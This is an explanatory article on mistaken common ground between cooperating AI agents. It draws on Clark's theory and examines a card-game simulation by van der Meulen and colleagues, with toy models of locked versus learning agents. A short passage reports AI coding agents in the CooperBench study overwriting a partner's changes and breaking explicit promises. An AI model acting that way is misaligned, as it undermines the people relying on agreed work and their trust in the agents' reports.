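# Mistaken common ground between cooperating AI agents

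## What is common ground, and what does it mean to be mistaken about it?

Common ground is what two or more agents all know or assume, and also believe they share. An agent here is anything that perceives its situation and acts on it, whether a person or an AI system. Agents that work together constantly rely on common ground so that they do not have to work out at every step what their partner knows and intends. Mistaken common ground occurs when an agent believes it shares common ground with a partner but does not. *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2024) describes a small simulation of a card game in which agents that wrongly believed they shared a way of playing shifted back towards playing for themselves.

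Suppose two AI agents have to check ten thousand names on a customer list for errors. One writes that it will take A to M, and the other agrees and says it will take N to Z. The first agent then checks everyone whose surname begins with A to M, while the second goes by first names. Both check Nora Adams, and neither checks Ann Young. Each agent does its part without error, and each would report that they had agreed on how to split the work.

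AI agents make similar mistakes in practice. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of AI coding agents compatible additions to make to the same program. Each agent could see only its own assignment, but the two could message each other at any time. Some agents duplicated their partner's work despite warnings, and some overwrote changes, believing that the two versions would merge cleanly.

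### What makes ground common

The modern account of common ground comes largely from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who described it in *Using Language* (1996) as, in effect, the sum of two people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions. Two people can have the same information without it being mutual. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, and sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about the visit, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had addressed one email to both of them, her visit would be common ground between the two men, and Fred could suggest lunch for three without first telling Barney that she was coming.

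What did the joint email supply that the separate ones lacked? Clark's answer, which builds on the philosopher David Lewis, is a shared basis: some event or situation, call it *b*, that does three jobs. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if and only if

1. every member has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to every member that every member has that information;
3. *b* indicates to every member that *p*.

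When two people agree to meet at Jordan Hall at eight, both believe that they made the agreement. Each can infer from the agreement that both believe this and that both expect to be there at that time. Clark holds that anything people use to coordinate, such as a convention, a precedent or a prominent landmark, works by being a shared basis of this kind.

In the customer list example, the two messages satisfy conditions 1 and 2, since both agents have the exchange on record and each can tell that the other has it too. Condition 3 fails because the exchange indicates a split by surname to one agent and a split by first name to the other. This failure is easy to miss because the exchange did take place and both agents agreed to it.

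Condition 1 can also fail, sometimes harmlessly. In another of Clark's cases, a father and son each believe it is mutual between them that the father will be home at six. The father relies on a note he left that the son never read, and the son relies on a note he left that the father never got. Their beliefs match, so dinner will presumably be on time, but neither has good reason to think the other shares his belief.

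Clark also points out that only an omniscient observer can state that something *is* common ground for two people. The two themselves can only believe that it is, and when they act "on the basis of our common ground" they are really acting on their individual beliefs, which can be mistaken. An agent acts the same way whether its belief about the common ground is true or false, at least until its partner's behaviour reveals the error.

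Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defined common ground as the information that a set of people "believe they share". On a loose reading, the two list-checkers would have common ground, since each believes that they share a plan. Their belief counts as a mistake only on the stricter reading that Clark's conditions supply. The mistake is about whether information is shared, not whether it is true. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* notes that it can be common ground between Fred and Barney that Napoleon was Greek. Their common ground is genuine even though Napoleon wasn't Greek, because each is right about what the other believes.

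### Grounding

Partners usually have to build their common ground. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call this grounding, the process by which people try to establish that one of them has understood what the other meant. In one recorded conversation, a man tries to ask a woman whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles just before the last word. She checks by repeating "have a car?", he confirms, and she answers no. According to Clark and Brennan, the man's first utterance was an interrogative sentence, but he had not yet managed to ask her anything. A contribution to a conversation requires a presentation by one party and an acceptance by the other, and the acceptance must include some evidence of understanding.

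Understanding is never perfect, so the partners look for enough evidence to believe mutually that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is stricter when more is at stake. Clark and Edward Schaefer found that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back word for word more than 70 percent of the time, whereas a nod is usually enough for a piece of gossip. People also try to keep their combined effort low, so they have a reason to stop once they have enough evidence. The partners may disagree about how much is enough. For example, a father teaching a game to a five-year-old may keep testing the boy long after the boy thinks he has understood.

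Clark and Brennan argue that speakers ordinarily want positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an acknowledgement, a next turn that fits, or continued attention. They reject the idea that speakers assume they have been understood unless they notice a sign of trouble, because people who looked only for trouble would often accept things on very little evidence.

But positive evidence of understanding can still be too weak to rule out a misunderstanding. The second list-checker's reply was an acknowledgement and a fitting next turn, which is fairly good evidence in ordinary conversation, but it fitted both ways of splitting the list equally well. A question about a single name, such as Nora Adams, would have distinguished the two.

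### Theory of mind and the default

Theory of mind is the ability to take someone else's perspective and estimate what they know, believe, want and intend. David Premack and Guy Woodruff popularised the term in 1978 with their work on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Partner modelling is the use of theory of mind in joint work. An agent estimates its partner's knowledge, beliefs, aims or strategy, and updates the estimate as the partner acts. Researchers often credit successful collaboration to partner modelling, but it is demanding and prone to error.

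Van der Meulen and colleagues side instead with Clark. As they read him, collaboration rests on common ground by default, and collaborators actively model one another only when a situation departs from that default. In their example, drivers who live in the same country know which side of the road to drive on and assume that everyone else knows it too, so they hardly think about other drivers' minds. But if someone drives towards them on the wrong side, they start to wonder what this person believes and wants.

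Some researchers dispute this picture, arguing that to realise one has common ground with somebody, one must know that the other knows that one knows, and so on up to about the fifth order. Common ground would then itself require demanding theory of mind. The traffic example counts against this argument where a whole population has rehearsed a convention for decades, but it is less persuasive for two agents that met an hour ago. Clark himself writes that people in conversation have to keep track of their common ground as it accumulates, which surely takes some attention to the partner. The default view is therefore probably safest as a claim that, while nothing seems wrong, agents keep assuming that the ground is shared and look less closely at one another.

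### Why false belief in common ground is the dangerous state

If the two list-checkers had known they had no agreed split, they would have asked each other, or at least looked at which names the other was working through before choosing their own. If they had really agreed on a split, they could have worked without looking. Because they mistakenly believed they had agreed, they took as few precautions as if they had, even though they were as badly coordinated as agents with no agreement.

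In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, a synthesis of work from nine fields, Abbaschian (2026) uses the term "common-ground overestimation" for the error in which one or both participants proceed as though they share information that they do not. Abbaschian argues that a divergence in understanding matters most when neither party notices it. People who notice trouble deal with it constantly and with little effort. The preprint cites a finding by Dingemanse and colleagues that speakers initiate repair, an attempt to expose and correct a misunderstanding, about once every 1.4 minutes. An agent that is sure of its common ground has no reason to initiate repair.

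The size of a divergence doesn't reliably indicate whether anyone will notice it. Abbaschian observes that a large one may produce obvious inconsistencies, whereas a small but consequential one can leave the interaction looking ordinary. If both agents had checked A to M by surname, half the alphabet would have been left unchecked, and someone would have noticed immediately. Instead, each returned a plausible set of checked names. Even a correct result doesn't rule out errors. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) examines teams of AI agents that answer the current task correctly while errors remain in the information they share.

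Most of this is argued rather than measured. Abbaschian concedes that the evidence is strongest for misunderstandings that someone revealed through correction and weakest for those that nobody noticed, which are the ones at issue here. To be safe, an agent that knows it lacks common ground also needs a way to ask or watch, and time to do it.

### Facts, strategy and defection

*Strategic common ground* is common ground about how partners will act together, as distinct from common ground about facts. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests pairs of AI agents on a maze in which each agent sees only a part, and both must agree on every move. The agents have to combine their views into a shared map with the same start and goal, which is common ground about facts. They also need strategic common ground, so they have to make their intended moves clear to each other and settle whether one of them leads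 or they alternate. Two agents with identical maps could still get stuck waiting if each believed the other was leading.

The phrase "strategic Common Ground" comes from van der Meulen and colleagues, whose simulated players see the same piles of cards on the table but initially differ in how eager they are to play their own. Mistakes about a partner's strategy come to light differently from mistakes about the surroundings. An agent with a wrong map may well discover the error by walking into a wall, but a wrong belief about the partner's plan shows up chiefly in the partner's actions, which an agent that trusts the plan has little reason to check.

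Mistaken common ground differs from defection, in which an agent could cooperate but chooses not to, usually because it does better for itself that way. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate ways that systems of several AI agents can fail. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), miscoordination occurs when agents with shared or aligned objectives fail to cooperate effectively, and conflict occurs when agents with divergent interests cannot reach an outcome that all of them accept. Mistaken common ground is one cause of miscoordination. It can occur without any conflict of interest, as it did between the list-checkers, who wanted the same thing.

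In a real transcript the two can be hard to tell apart. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), which studies negotiation between AI agents, includes a coding rubric for distinguishing them. The rubric applies the label "misaligned mental models" only when agents' proposals reveal incompatible assumptions about the task or about each other. In its example, one agent plans to use all 10 units of a resource because it believes its partner needs none, while the partner insists that it needs 6. The label does not apply if both agents understand the situation in the same way and want the same scarce units. Abandoning an explicit agreement rightly has a separate label, because the agreement existed and one party left it. Khatua and colleagues also saw coding agents break explicit promises, so wrong expectations about a partner were only part of what went wrong in their study.

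It matters whether an agent is defecting or mistaken, because penalties may deter a defector but won't correct an agent that sincerely believes it is following the plan.

### One-sided and two-sided mistakes

A mistake about common ground is *one-sided* if only one of the two agents wrongly believes that common ground exists, and *two-sided* if both do.

Clark gives examples of both one-sided and two-sided mistakes, though he does not use these names. In the one-sided example, a father gets his son to a surprise party by telling him that the neighbours have a new dog to show him. The son then takes the dog to be common ground, but the father knows that it is not. One-sided mistakes can also arise without a lie, as when one partner treats a proposal as settled while the other thinks it is still open. In the two-sided example, a father and son are looking at a shell on a beach. The father assumes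 they mutually believe it to be a snail shell, while the son assumes they mutually believe it to be a conch. The error surfaces only when the father later asks about the snail shell and the son replies, "What snail shell?"

*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) starts from the simplifying assumption that common ground is common belief, meaning that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. It follows that a proposition is common belief in a group if and only if each member believes that it is. Two agents therefore cannot both be wrong in taking the same proposition to be common ground between them, because if both take it to be so, then it is. They can both be mistaken only if they take different propositions to be common ground, as with snail and conch in the second example, or surnames and first names.

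Each list-checker believes that the two of them agreed on *some* split, and that this is common belief between them. By Stalnaker's result, it is therefore common belief, even though they never agreed on one. If a supervisor asked whether they had agreed on a split, both would sincerely say yes. To find the mistake, the supervisor would have to ask each of them separately what the split was.

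## What did the simulation that described the failure do and find?

Van der Meulen and colleagues published their simulation in June 2024, in the proceedings of a conference on hybrid human-AI systems. They mainly wanted to show that agents do better at a joint task when they allow for each other's perspective, and that once a pair has found common ground it can stop doing so and play just as well. They bring up mistaken common ground as a qualification, because a pair can stop safely only if its common ground is genuine. Most of the numbers in the paper therefore come from pairs that were right about their common ground, and only a few paragraphs and a small table cover pairs that were wrong.

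### The card game

The agents play a two-player version of The Game, a cooperative card game by Steffen Benndorf. The deck has 98 cards, numbered 2 to 99. Two of the four piles on the table start at 1 and count up, and the other two start at 100 and count down. Each player holds seven cards and cannot see the other player's. On each turn, a player must add two to seven cards to the piles, then draws back up to seven.

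A card on an upward pile has to be higher than the one beneath it, and a card on a downward pile has to be lower. But a card exactly ten away from the top card can go on either kind of pile, whether it is higher or lower. For example, a player can put a 5 on an upward pile showing 15, which gives the players another chance to use the numbers in between. The game ends when a player cannot play the minimum number of cards, which falls to one a turn once the deck runs out. The score is the total number of cards the two players have played.

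The players share one score, so neither can gain at the other's expense. They still have to coordinate, because every card one plays changes what the other can do. Suppose an upward pile shows 30 and a player holds 33. Playing it rules out 31 and 32 on that pile, and the partner may be holding one of them. Keeping it is also risky, because the partner may play a 40, and then the 33 can't go on that pile. People playing the commercial game can warn each other not to play on a pile, as long as they don't reveal any numbers. The simulated agents cannot talk at all, so they learn about each other only from the cards.

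Van der Meulen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two players, purple and yellow, and a downward pile on which yellow has played a 57. Purple adds 53 and 50. Yellow then raises the pile by playing a 60, which is allowed because it is exactly ten above the 50. Purple holds a 59, which could not go on this pile while the top card was 57 or lower but would now fit on the 60 without skipping any numbers. However, yellow adds a 56 in the same turn, before purple can play the 59. Purple may still get rid of it on an upward pile or after another jump of ten, but has lost the best chance to play it. Yellow could not have known about the 59. If the pair had been in the habit of leaving a pile alone after a jump of ten, purple could have played it.

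### How an agent decides whether to play an extra card

Each agent has three adjustable features that govern whether it plays more than the required two cards. Van der Meulen and colleagues based these features on interviews about how people play.

*Self-benefit* concerns whether the agent itself would do better to play another card now or wait for more information. The agent raises or lowers it according to its average score over ten rounds (500 games). When self-benefit is at its maximum, the agent plays only the two compulsory cards, because waiting is always better from its own point of view. The paper calls this egocentric play, and mistaken pairs decline towards this solo strategy.

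An agent's *eagerness* depends on how its partner plays. The agent tends to put down many cards at once if its partner does, and to hold back if its partner plays fewer cards than the agent expected. It also becomes less eager when it is playing too many cards compared with its partner, to leave the partner some room.

An agent's *cooperativeness* goes up when joint performance improves and down when it gets worse. Cooperativeness controls how strongly the agent adjusts its eagerness.

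The agent plays an extra card if

self-benefit × total number of cards > eagerness × difference

where the difference is the gap between the card and the nearest pile. Dividing both sides by eagerness shows what the rule amounts to. The agent plays the card if the gap is smaller than self-benefit × total ÷ eagerness, so the features together set the widest gap that it will accept. To take some made-up values, an agent with a self-benefit of 0.05 and an eagerness of 1, in a deck of 98 cards, has a limit of 4.9. It will play an extra card that is up to 4 away from a pile. Two agents have a workable joint strategy if their limits suit each other, and the limits don't have to be equal. Van der Meulen and colleagues found that one agent could end up playing more eagerly than the other to make the combination work.

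The inequality doesn't match the paper's description of the agents. If the agent's eagerness doubles to 2, its limit falls to 2.45 and it plays fewer extra cards, when a more eager agent should play more. Raising self-benefit makes the agent play more cards, but in the paper an agent with maximum self-benefit plays as few as it can. Reversing the inequality would correct both effects, but the agent would then favour cards with wide gaps, and the paper describes agents that play a card with a gap of 2 more often than one with a gap of 7. Swapping self-benefit and eagerness in the formula would make it fit the description.

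A simple misprint seems less likely because the same inequality appears in *Finding Common Ground*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI. Perhaps a low value of "eagerness" stands for an eager agent in the program. This doesn't cast doubt on the scores, but anyone rebuilding the simulation from the two papers would have to guess.

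The agents' learning is also limited, because they can only become more or less willing to play additional cards. As far as the papers describe them, the three features don't affect the two compulsory cards. If the 60 and the 56 were yellow's whole turn in the example above, both were compulsory, and no setting of the features would have kept the window open for purple's 59. The agents also couldn't have learned to leave a pile alone after a jump of ten, because none of the features refers to jumps.

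### When an agent locks

An agent assumes that it has common ground with its partner when two conditions hold:

1. it no longer notices any change in its partner's behaviour, so it stops adjusting its eagerness;
2. it no longer notices any change in the score as a result of its own behaviour, so it stops adjusting its self-benefit.

The agent then locks, meaning that it keeps its current strategy and stops modelling its partner. The workshop paper specifies that the agent watches how many cards its partner plays and whether the score has stayed the same for *n* games, but it gives no value for *n*.

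Van der Meulen and colleagues say that an agent "believes" in common ground when it has met these conditions. The agent does not represent what its partner believes. Each agent decides for itself when to lock, and neither condition depends on whether its partner has locked or is about to. A partner that has played steadily for a while may have settled on a strategy or may not have made its next adjustment yet.

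The outcome therefore depends heavily on when each agent locks. If both agents meet the conditions at the same time, their collaboration remains stable. If one locks when its partner was just about to, the joint strategy still lasts a good while, and in general it lasts longer the more accurately the agents judged when to lock. Van der Meulen and colleagues consider a pair especially vulnerable when it plays well in one round and then badly in many games of the next. They point to a pair that started with high skill and had a near miss in rounds 9 to 11. The pair recovered because both agents were still learning from each other. According to the paper, the equilibrium would have collapsed if one of them had already concluded that its partner had stopped changing.

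### How well the successful pairs played

Each run of the simulation had 100 rounds of 50 games, or 5,000 games in all. Van der Meulen and colleagues averaged over 50 games because some shuffles are much harder than others. They used three settings, in which the pair of agents started with low, medium or high skill.

The pairs in all three settings scored about 87 to 90, leaving 8 to 11 of the 98 cards unplayed. Fewer than ten is excellent by the game's own standard. Scores stayed level after the agents locked, even though every game began with a new shuffle. This is the main evidence that agents with genuine common ground can stop modelling each other without doing worse. It is reasonably good evidence for this game, because the agents used their locked strategies on thousands of hands they had never seen.

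Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that if the situation is more complex than the agents perceived, they may lock into a mediocre strategy and never discover a better one, since neither is still looking. Both agents are still following the same joint strategy, so they aren't mistaken about their common ground.

The paper also compares 30 rounds of collaborative play with 30 rounds of solo play. A paired *t*-test gave *t* = 14.93 with 29 degrees of freedom and *p* < 0.0001, so the advantage of collaboration was very unlikely to be chance. Multiplying *t* by the standard error of the difference, 0.174, gives an average advantage of about 2.6 cards a game, or roughly 3 percent of the score. The *p*-value is tiny because this small advantage was consistent from round to round.

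If mistaken pairs end up playing the same solo strategy as in this comparison, they finish about 2.6 cards a game worse off than successful pairs, with a score of around 85. In the workshop paper, the same kind of agents score 45 to 60 before they have learned anything, so even a pair that had returned to solo play would do far better than a pair of beginners. A mistaken pair might do worse than this while returning to solo play, if one agent's play got in the way of the other's, but the paper has no measurements of that. The *t*-test involved no mistaken agents, but it shows that a pair has something to lose by returning to solo play, and gives a rough estimate of how much.

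### The table of true and false beliefs

The best-known part of the result is a table of what happens to a pair after training, depending on whether each agent is right to believe in common ground. With the symbols put into words, it looks like this:

| | Agent *b* believes in common ground and is right | Agent *b* believes in common ground and is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent *a* believes in common ground and is right** | Successful collaboration | Slow decline towards solo strategy |
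| **Agent *a* believes in common ground and is wrong** | Slow decline towards solo strategy | Rapid decline towards solo strategy |

In all four cells, both agents believe they have common ground, and only the truth of their beliefs varies. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of common ground, which is symmetric, so if *a* has common ground with *b*, then *b* has it with *a*. When both agents believe they have it, they must both be right or both be wrong, so the two cells in which only one is right are impossible if the definition is taken literally.

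On a more charitable reading, the original table shows whether each agent is right that its partner has settled, which is what an agent looks for before it locks. That would explain why most of the table's labels attach common ground to a single agent, as "CG*a*" or "CG*b*". Suppose *b* locks in round 40, after a stretch in which *a* happened to play steadily, but *a* is still learning and keeps adjusting until it locks in round 60. By then *b*'s play has stopped changing, so *a* is right that *b* has settled. Both agents now assume common ground, but only *b* did so by misreading its partner. This fits the paper's remark that the failure occurs when the agents' moments of locking do not overlap.

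The text next to the table describes a somewhat different case. Agent *a* falsely assumes common ground and stops modelling *b*, while *b* continues to model *a*. Agent *b* may then settle on a balance that doesn't suit *a*, in which case both agents have locked and, on the reading above, the pair belongs in one of the mixed cells. Otherwise, *b* never finds common ground or comes to believe in it, so the table has no cell for the pair.

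In the three failing cells of the table, both agents believe in common ground that isn't there, so all three mistakes are strictly two-sided. The only strictly one-sided mistake is in the pair where *b* never settles. Van der Meulen and colleagues say collaboration can break down this way, but they don't say how fast. The usual summary, that decline is slow when one agent is mistaken and rapid when both are, is therefore correct only if "mistaken" means wrong about whether the partner has settled. A locked agent whose partner is still learning may well decline slowly too, but the table doesn't show this.

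It is also unclear how a locked pair can decline, since a locked agent no longer updates its behaviour. Two agents with fixed strategies will have good and bad games depending on the cards, but their average score over many random shuffles should stay the same. For play to drift towards the solo strategy, something has to keep changing. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a "slow adoption of egocentric strategies", which an agent can stop only by modelling its partner again, so some adjustment apparently continues after locking. They don't identify this adjustment, which any explanation of the two speeds must include.

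### The 2025 version

In the workshop paper, the three researchers compare the 2024 model with a new one. They now describe the original as an *associative learning* model, in which agents adjust their play according to what they observe of their partner and the score. In 2024 they had described the same adjustments as an implicit use of theory of mind. The change affects how to understand what an agent gives up when it locks. On the associative description, it stops adjusting a few numbers in response to its partner's play, rather than ceasing to wonder what the partner thinks.

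The researchers draw the underlying distinction in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025), a working paper on common misconceptions. Someone who opens a door for a colleague may have thought about what the colleague wants or may be acting out of habit, and an observer can't tell which.

The new model reasons about the partner explicitly. An agent begins by working out the widest gap it can play without much risk of blocking its partner's cards, where "much risk" means a chance of 20 percent or more. The example in the paper is a gap of 3, and a quick calculation for the opening turn gives the same answer. The agent can see its own seven cards, which leaves 91 that it can't see, and its partner holds seven of those. A gap of 3 skips two numbers. The chance that the partner holds at least one of them is

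1 − (84 × 83) ÷ (91 × 90) ≈ 15 percent.

A gap of 4 skips three numbers, and the chance rises to about 22 percent, which is over the limit.

To leave its partner space to play a card that is 3 away, the agent should then play only cards that are up to 2 away. This is level-1 theory of mind in the model. At level 2, the agent allows for its partner doing the same and plays only cards that are up to 1 away, and so on down to 0. An agent that reached 0 would be so cautious that its own cards became unplayable. The pair does best if one agent plays exactly one level above the other. Once an agent is certain of its partner's level, it stops reasoning about the partner and no longer changes how far away a card it will play.

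Both kinds of agent started at about 45 to 60 points. The associative pairs slowly climbed to about 88, while the recursive pairs quickly levelled off at 83 to 85, depending on the levels of the two agents. The paper gives these as points out of 100, but the deck has only 98 cards, so the figures are probably approximate. Explicit reasoning thus brought a pair to a stable strategy sooner, but a slightly worse one. The recursive pairs scored about as well as solo play would have done in the 2024 comparison, if solo play fell 2.6 cards short of 87 to 90. These figures come from different experiments and may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that reasoning about one's partner isn't automatically an advantage in this game.

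The workshop paper makes it clearer than the 2024 paper does that the mistake is one-sided, since one agent has locked and the other has not. If the associative agents lock at about the same moment, their play remains stable. If one of them is wrong, it is "blissfully unaware" while its partner keeps updating, and the collaboration becomes less fruitful. Unlike the 2024 paper, the workshop paper doesn't mention slow and rapid decline, or a case in which both agents are wrong. It also doesn't report any mistakes by recursive agents. A recursive agent that froze after misjudging its partner's level would presumably be in much the same position, and the pair might then be too cautious or keep blocking each other's cards.

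### How far the evidence goes

The claim about slow and rapid decline appears only as a description in a table. The graph of scores over 100 rounds covers only pairs that converged, not pairs in decline. Van der Meulen and colleagues also give no rate, so a "rapid" decline could take two rounds or twenty. They write that establishing common ground "does occasionally fail", but they don't report how many pairs they ran, how many failed, or how many failed in each way. They presumably saw some pairs decline, since they report the drift as a result. But the collapse they describe for rounds 9 to 11 is only what they think would have happened if one agent had locked too early. They could easily have tested this by locking one agent by hand and letting the simulation run on, and then doing the same with both.

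The simulation is also narrow, with only one game. Van der Meulen and colleagues acknowledge that because the game allows few actions, common ground mostly comes down to how many cards to play. They would like to try resource allocation and teaching, where partners have more to disagree about. The agents in each pair also share the same design and way of learning, and they never meet a new partner. In their 2025 working paper, the researchers restate the main finding with an explicit condition. Partners can rely on an established strategy without continuing to reflect on each other, provided that neither the rules of the game nor the partner changes. The finding about locking is therefore reassuring only under that condition, and the simulation provides little evidence about such changes, which are the most obvious way for genuine common ground to become outdated.

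No fuller version of the study seems to have appeared. As of October 2026, Leiden University's *Ramira van der Meulen* page still lists her as a PhD candidate. Her publications there include the working paper, the workshop contributions and a 2026 piece on theory of mind in education, but no thesis, journal version or further simulation of The Game. No independent replication has turned up either.

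The nearest later experiment, in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), uses a different card game. People and AI systems play The Mind, in which two players must put down all their cards in ascending order without talking or taking turns. Each plays a card when it seems to be the next lowest, so a player can learn something from how long the partner has waited. The researchers pair each participant with artificial partners that follow different cognitive strategies. An experimenter who controls the partner's strategy could, in principle, tell exactly when a participant is wrong about it. But the mental state in question here is the value of the partner's lowest card, a fact about the partner's hand, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether the two players share a strategy or wrongly believe that they do.

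## Why would a one-sided mistake do slow damage and a two-sided mistake rapid damage?

In every failing pair in van der Meulen and colleagues' table, both agents have locked. This counts against the intuitive explanation that when only one agent is mistaken, its partner is still paying attention and can make up for some of the error, while nobody can when both are mistaken. Two mismatched but fixed strategies should also lose about as many points in round 90 as in round 50, so something must still be changing if the score declines.

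### What could still be moving

When only one agent has locked, changes in its partner's policy (its rule for choosing actions) could explain a decline. They can't explain the rapid decline, which occurs in pairs where both agents have locked. Van der Meulen and colleagues mention a pair of the first kind, in which *b* goes on modelling *a* after *a* has locked. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected reward can change while its own policy stays the same, because other agents update theirs.

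Locking might also leave some feature of the agent free to change. The 2024 paper freezes eagerness and self-benefit but doesn't mention whether the third feature, cooperativeness, freezes too. A later paper by the same researchers, in the workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues, freezes all three together. Even if cooperativeness could still change, it would make no difference, because it only controls how strongly an agent adjusts its eagerness, which is already frozen.

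Self-benefit is a better candidate. If an agent's partner seemed steady but the score did not, the agent would ignore its partner's play while still adjusting its self-benefit. An agent with maximum self-benefit plays entirely for itself, so this could explain why failing pairs drift towards the solo strategy in particular. But an agent that finds only its partner steady has met just one of the two conditions for locking, so by the researchers' definition it doesn't yet believe in common ground.

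A fixed rule can also produce changing behaviour if it responds to the past. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games in which each player can cooperate or defect. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. If two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting, and a second mistake at the wrong moment leaves both defecting every time, though neither has changed its rule. The locked card players don't appear to have this kind of memory, since their features are fixed numbers and every game starts with a new deal.

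Finally, the task itself might change. This is common in practice, though it doesn't happen in the simulation, where the deck and the rules stay the same.

Any explanation must also fit the successful pairs, whose scores stay level even though their agents have locked too. The paper doesn't settle which explanation, if any, is right.

### One locked agent and one learner

A small model shows how much depends on the partner's way of learning. It is an invented illustration and not part of the simulation. Suppose that two agents have eagerness values *a* and *b*, which should add up to 1. If they add up to more, the agents crowd each other's cards, and if they add up to less, both hold back too much. The loss in each round is the square of the gap:

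loss = (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Agent *a* wrongly concludes that the pair has settled and locks at 0.7, while *b* stands at 0.5. The values add up to 1.2, so the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. What happens next depends on *b*, which has three options:

- It locks as well, and the loss stays at 0.04.
- It compensates. The value that fits *a* is 0.3, and *b* moves halfway there after each round, to 0.4, then 0.35, and so on.
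- It imitates. It moves halfway towards *a*'s own value of 0.7 after each round, to 0.6, then 0.65, and so on.

| Loss | *b* locks | *b* compensates | *b* imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Round 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Round 3 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |
| Eventually | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |

A learning partner can absorb the other agent's mistake by compensating for it, but it makes the damage worse if it imitates the mistake. When the partner imitates, the one-sided mistake eventually does four times as much damage as the two-sided one, the reverse of the published pattern.

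Copying *a* would remove the loss if the task required the two values to be equal, as when two drivers have to choose the same side of the road. Economists call actions strategic complements when one party doing more makes it worthwhile for the other to do more, and strategic substitutes when it makes it worthwhile for the other to do less. Copying suits complements, but the eagerness values in the model are substitutes, so copying does harm.

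The distinction also matters in larger groups. Camerer and Fehr, in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, argue that a selfish minority can lead a whole group not to cooperate if its behaviour gives the unselfish majority an incentive to copy it. That majority copies because it benefits from doing so, whereas agent *b* in the model copies even though it doesn't benefit, so a better learner in its place would stop.

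The simulated card players mostly imitate their partners, in that their eagerness tends to follow their partner's. When an agent holds back to leave its partner room, it does so because it has been playing more cards than its partner, so holding back also brings their play closer together.

In the workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues, the same researchers explain that an agent adjusts its eagerness according to whether accommodating its partner has improved the score. This should steer it away from harmful imitation, and some successful pairs settled on unequal eagerness. The recursive agents in the workshop paper need to compensate because they do best when one plays exactly one level above the other.

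Compensating also takes more information than imitating. *b* can imitate *a* just by watching it, but to compensate it has to know how the two values combine. It can't work this out from the loss alone, because a sum of 1.2 and a sum of 0.8 both give a loss of 0.04. It would have to try a higher or a lower value and see whether the loss fell.

In the card game, luck obscures the result of such a trial. The researchers' comparison of collaborative and solo play had a standard error of 0.174 over 30 rounds, which implies that the difference varied by about 0.95 cards from round to round. If comparisons between two collaborative strategies are about as noisy, a learner could easily miss a mismatch that worsened the result by half a card a game. Averaging over ten rounds, as the agents do for self-benefit, would reduce the noise to about 0.3 cards, but the learner would then be slow to notice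 a change.

### When the task changes

Now suppose both agents start at 0.5, so that they fit perfectly, but the sum the task requires rises by 0.1 each round, starting at 1.1 in the first. In one pair, both agents have locked. In the other, only *a* has locked, and *b* closes half of the remaining gap after each round.

| Loss | Both locked | *b* closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
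| Round 2 | 0.04 | 0.0225 |
| Round 3 | 0.09 | 0.0306 |
| Round 10 | 1.00 | 0.0399 |

The two speeds do appear here. When both agents are locked, the gap grows by 0.1 every round and the loss grows with the square of the gap. When one agent is still learning, the gap approaches 0.2, because at that size *b* closes 0.1 after each round, the same amount the task adds. The loss therefore never passes 0.04.

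By the same reasoning, if *b* closed only a tenth of the gap each time, the gap and the loss would both approach 1, and the loss would be 25 times what it is with the faster learner. If *b*'s eagerness couldn't rise above 1, it would reach that limit in about the seventh round, and the gap would then widen by 0.1 a round again. If *b* imitated *a* instead, the loss would be the same as if both had locked, because *a* stays at 0.5 and *b* is already there.

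A changing task can't explain the published table, although it can produce slow damage when one agent has locked and rapid damage when both have. The pair that declines fastest in this example was right about its common ground when it locked, and the task changed afterwards. If this were the explanation, the successful pairs in the simulation should decline as fast as the pairs in which both agents were mistaken, but they remain stable.

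This suggests that in a changing environment, being right when they lock protects agents only temporarily. It also suggests that a pair might keep most of the savings from locking if one agent kept learning and could compensate fast enough.

### A fixed partner is easier to learn about

The worked model leaves out one advantage of a locked partner, which is that its behavior doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, an environment is *stationary* if its workings don't change over time. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, explain that this makes learning simpler because the same action in the same situation can keep earning the same expected reward, so past experience remains a useful guide. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, which is non-stationary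 because their behavior changes as they learn.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe this as a moving target, because one agent's best strategy depends on what the others do and shifts whenever they adapt. If the others aren't learning, ordinary single-agent methods are enough. A learning partner's changes come from a structured learning process, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, so an agent can't average them away as random variation.

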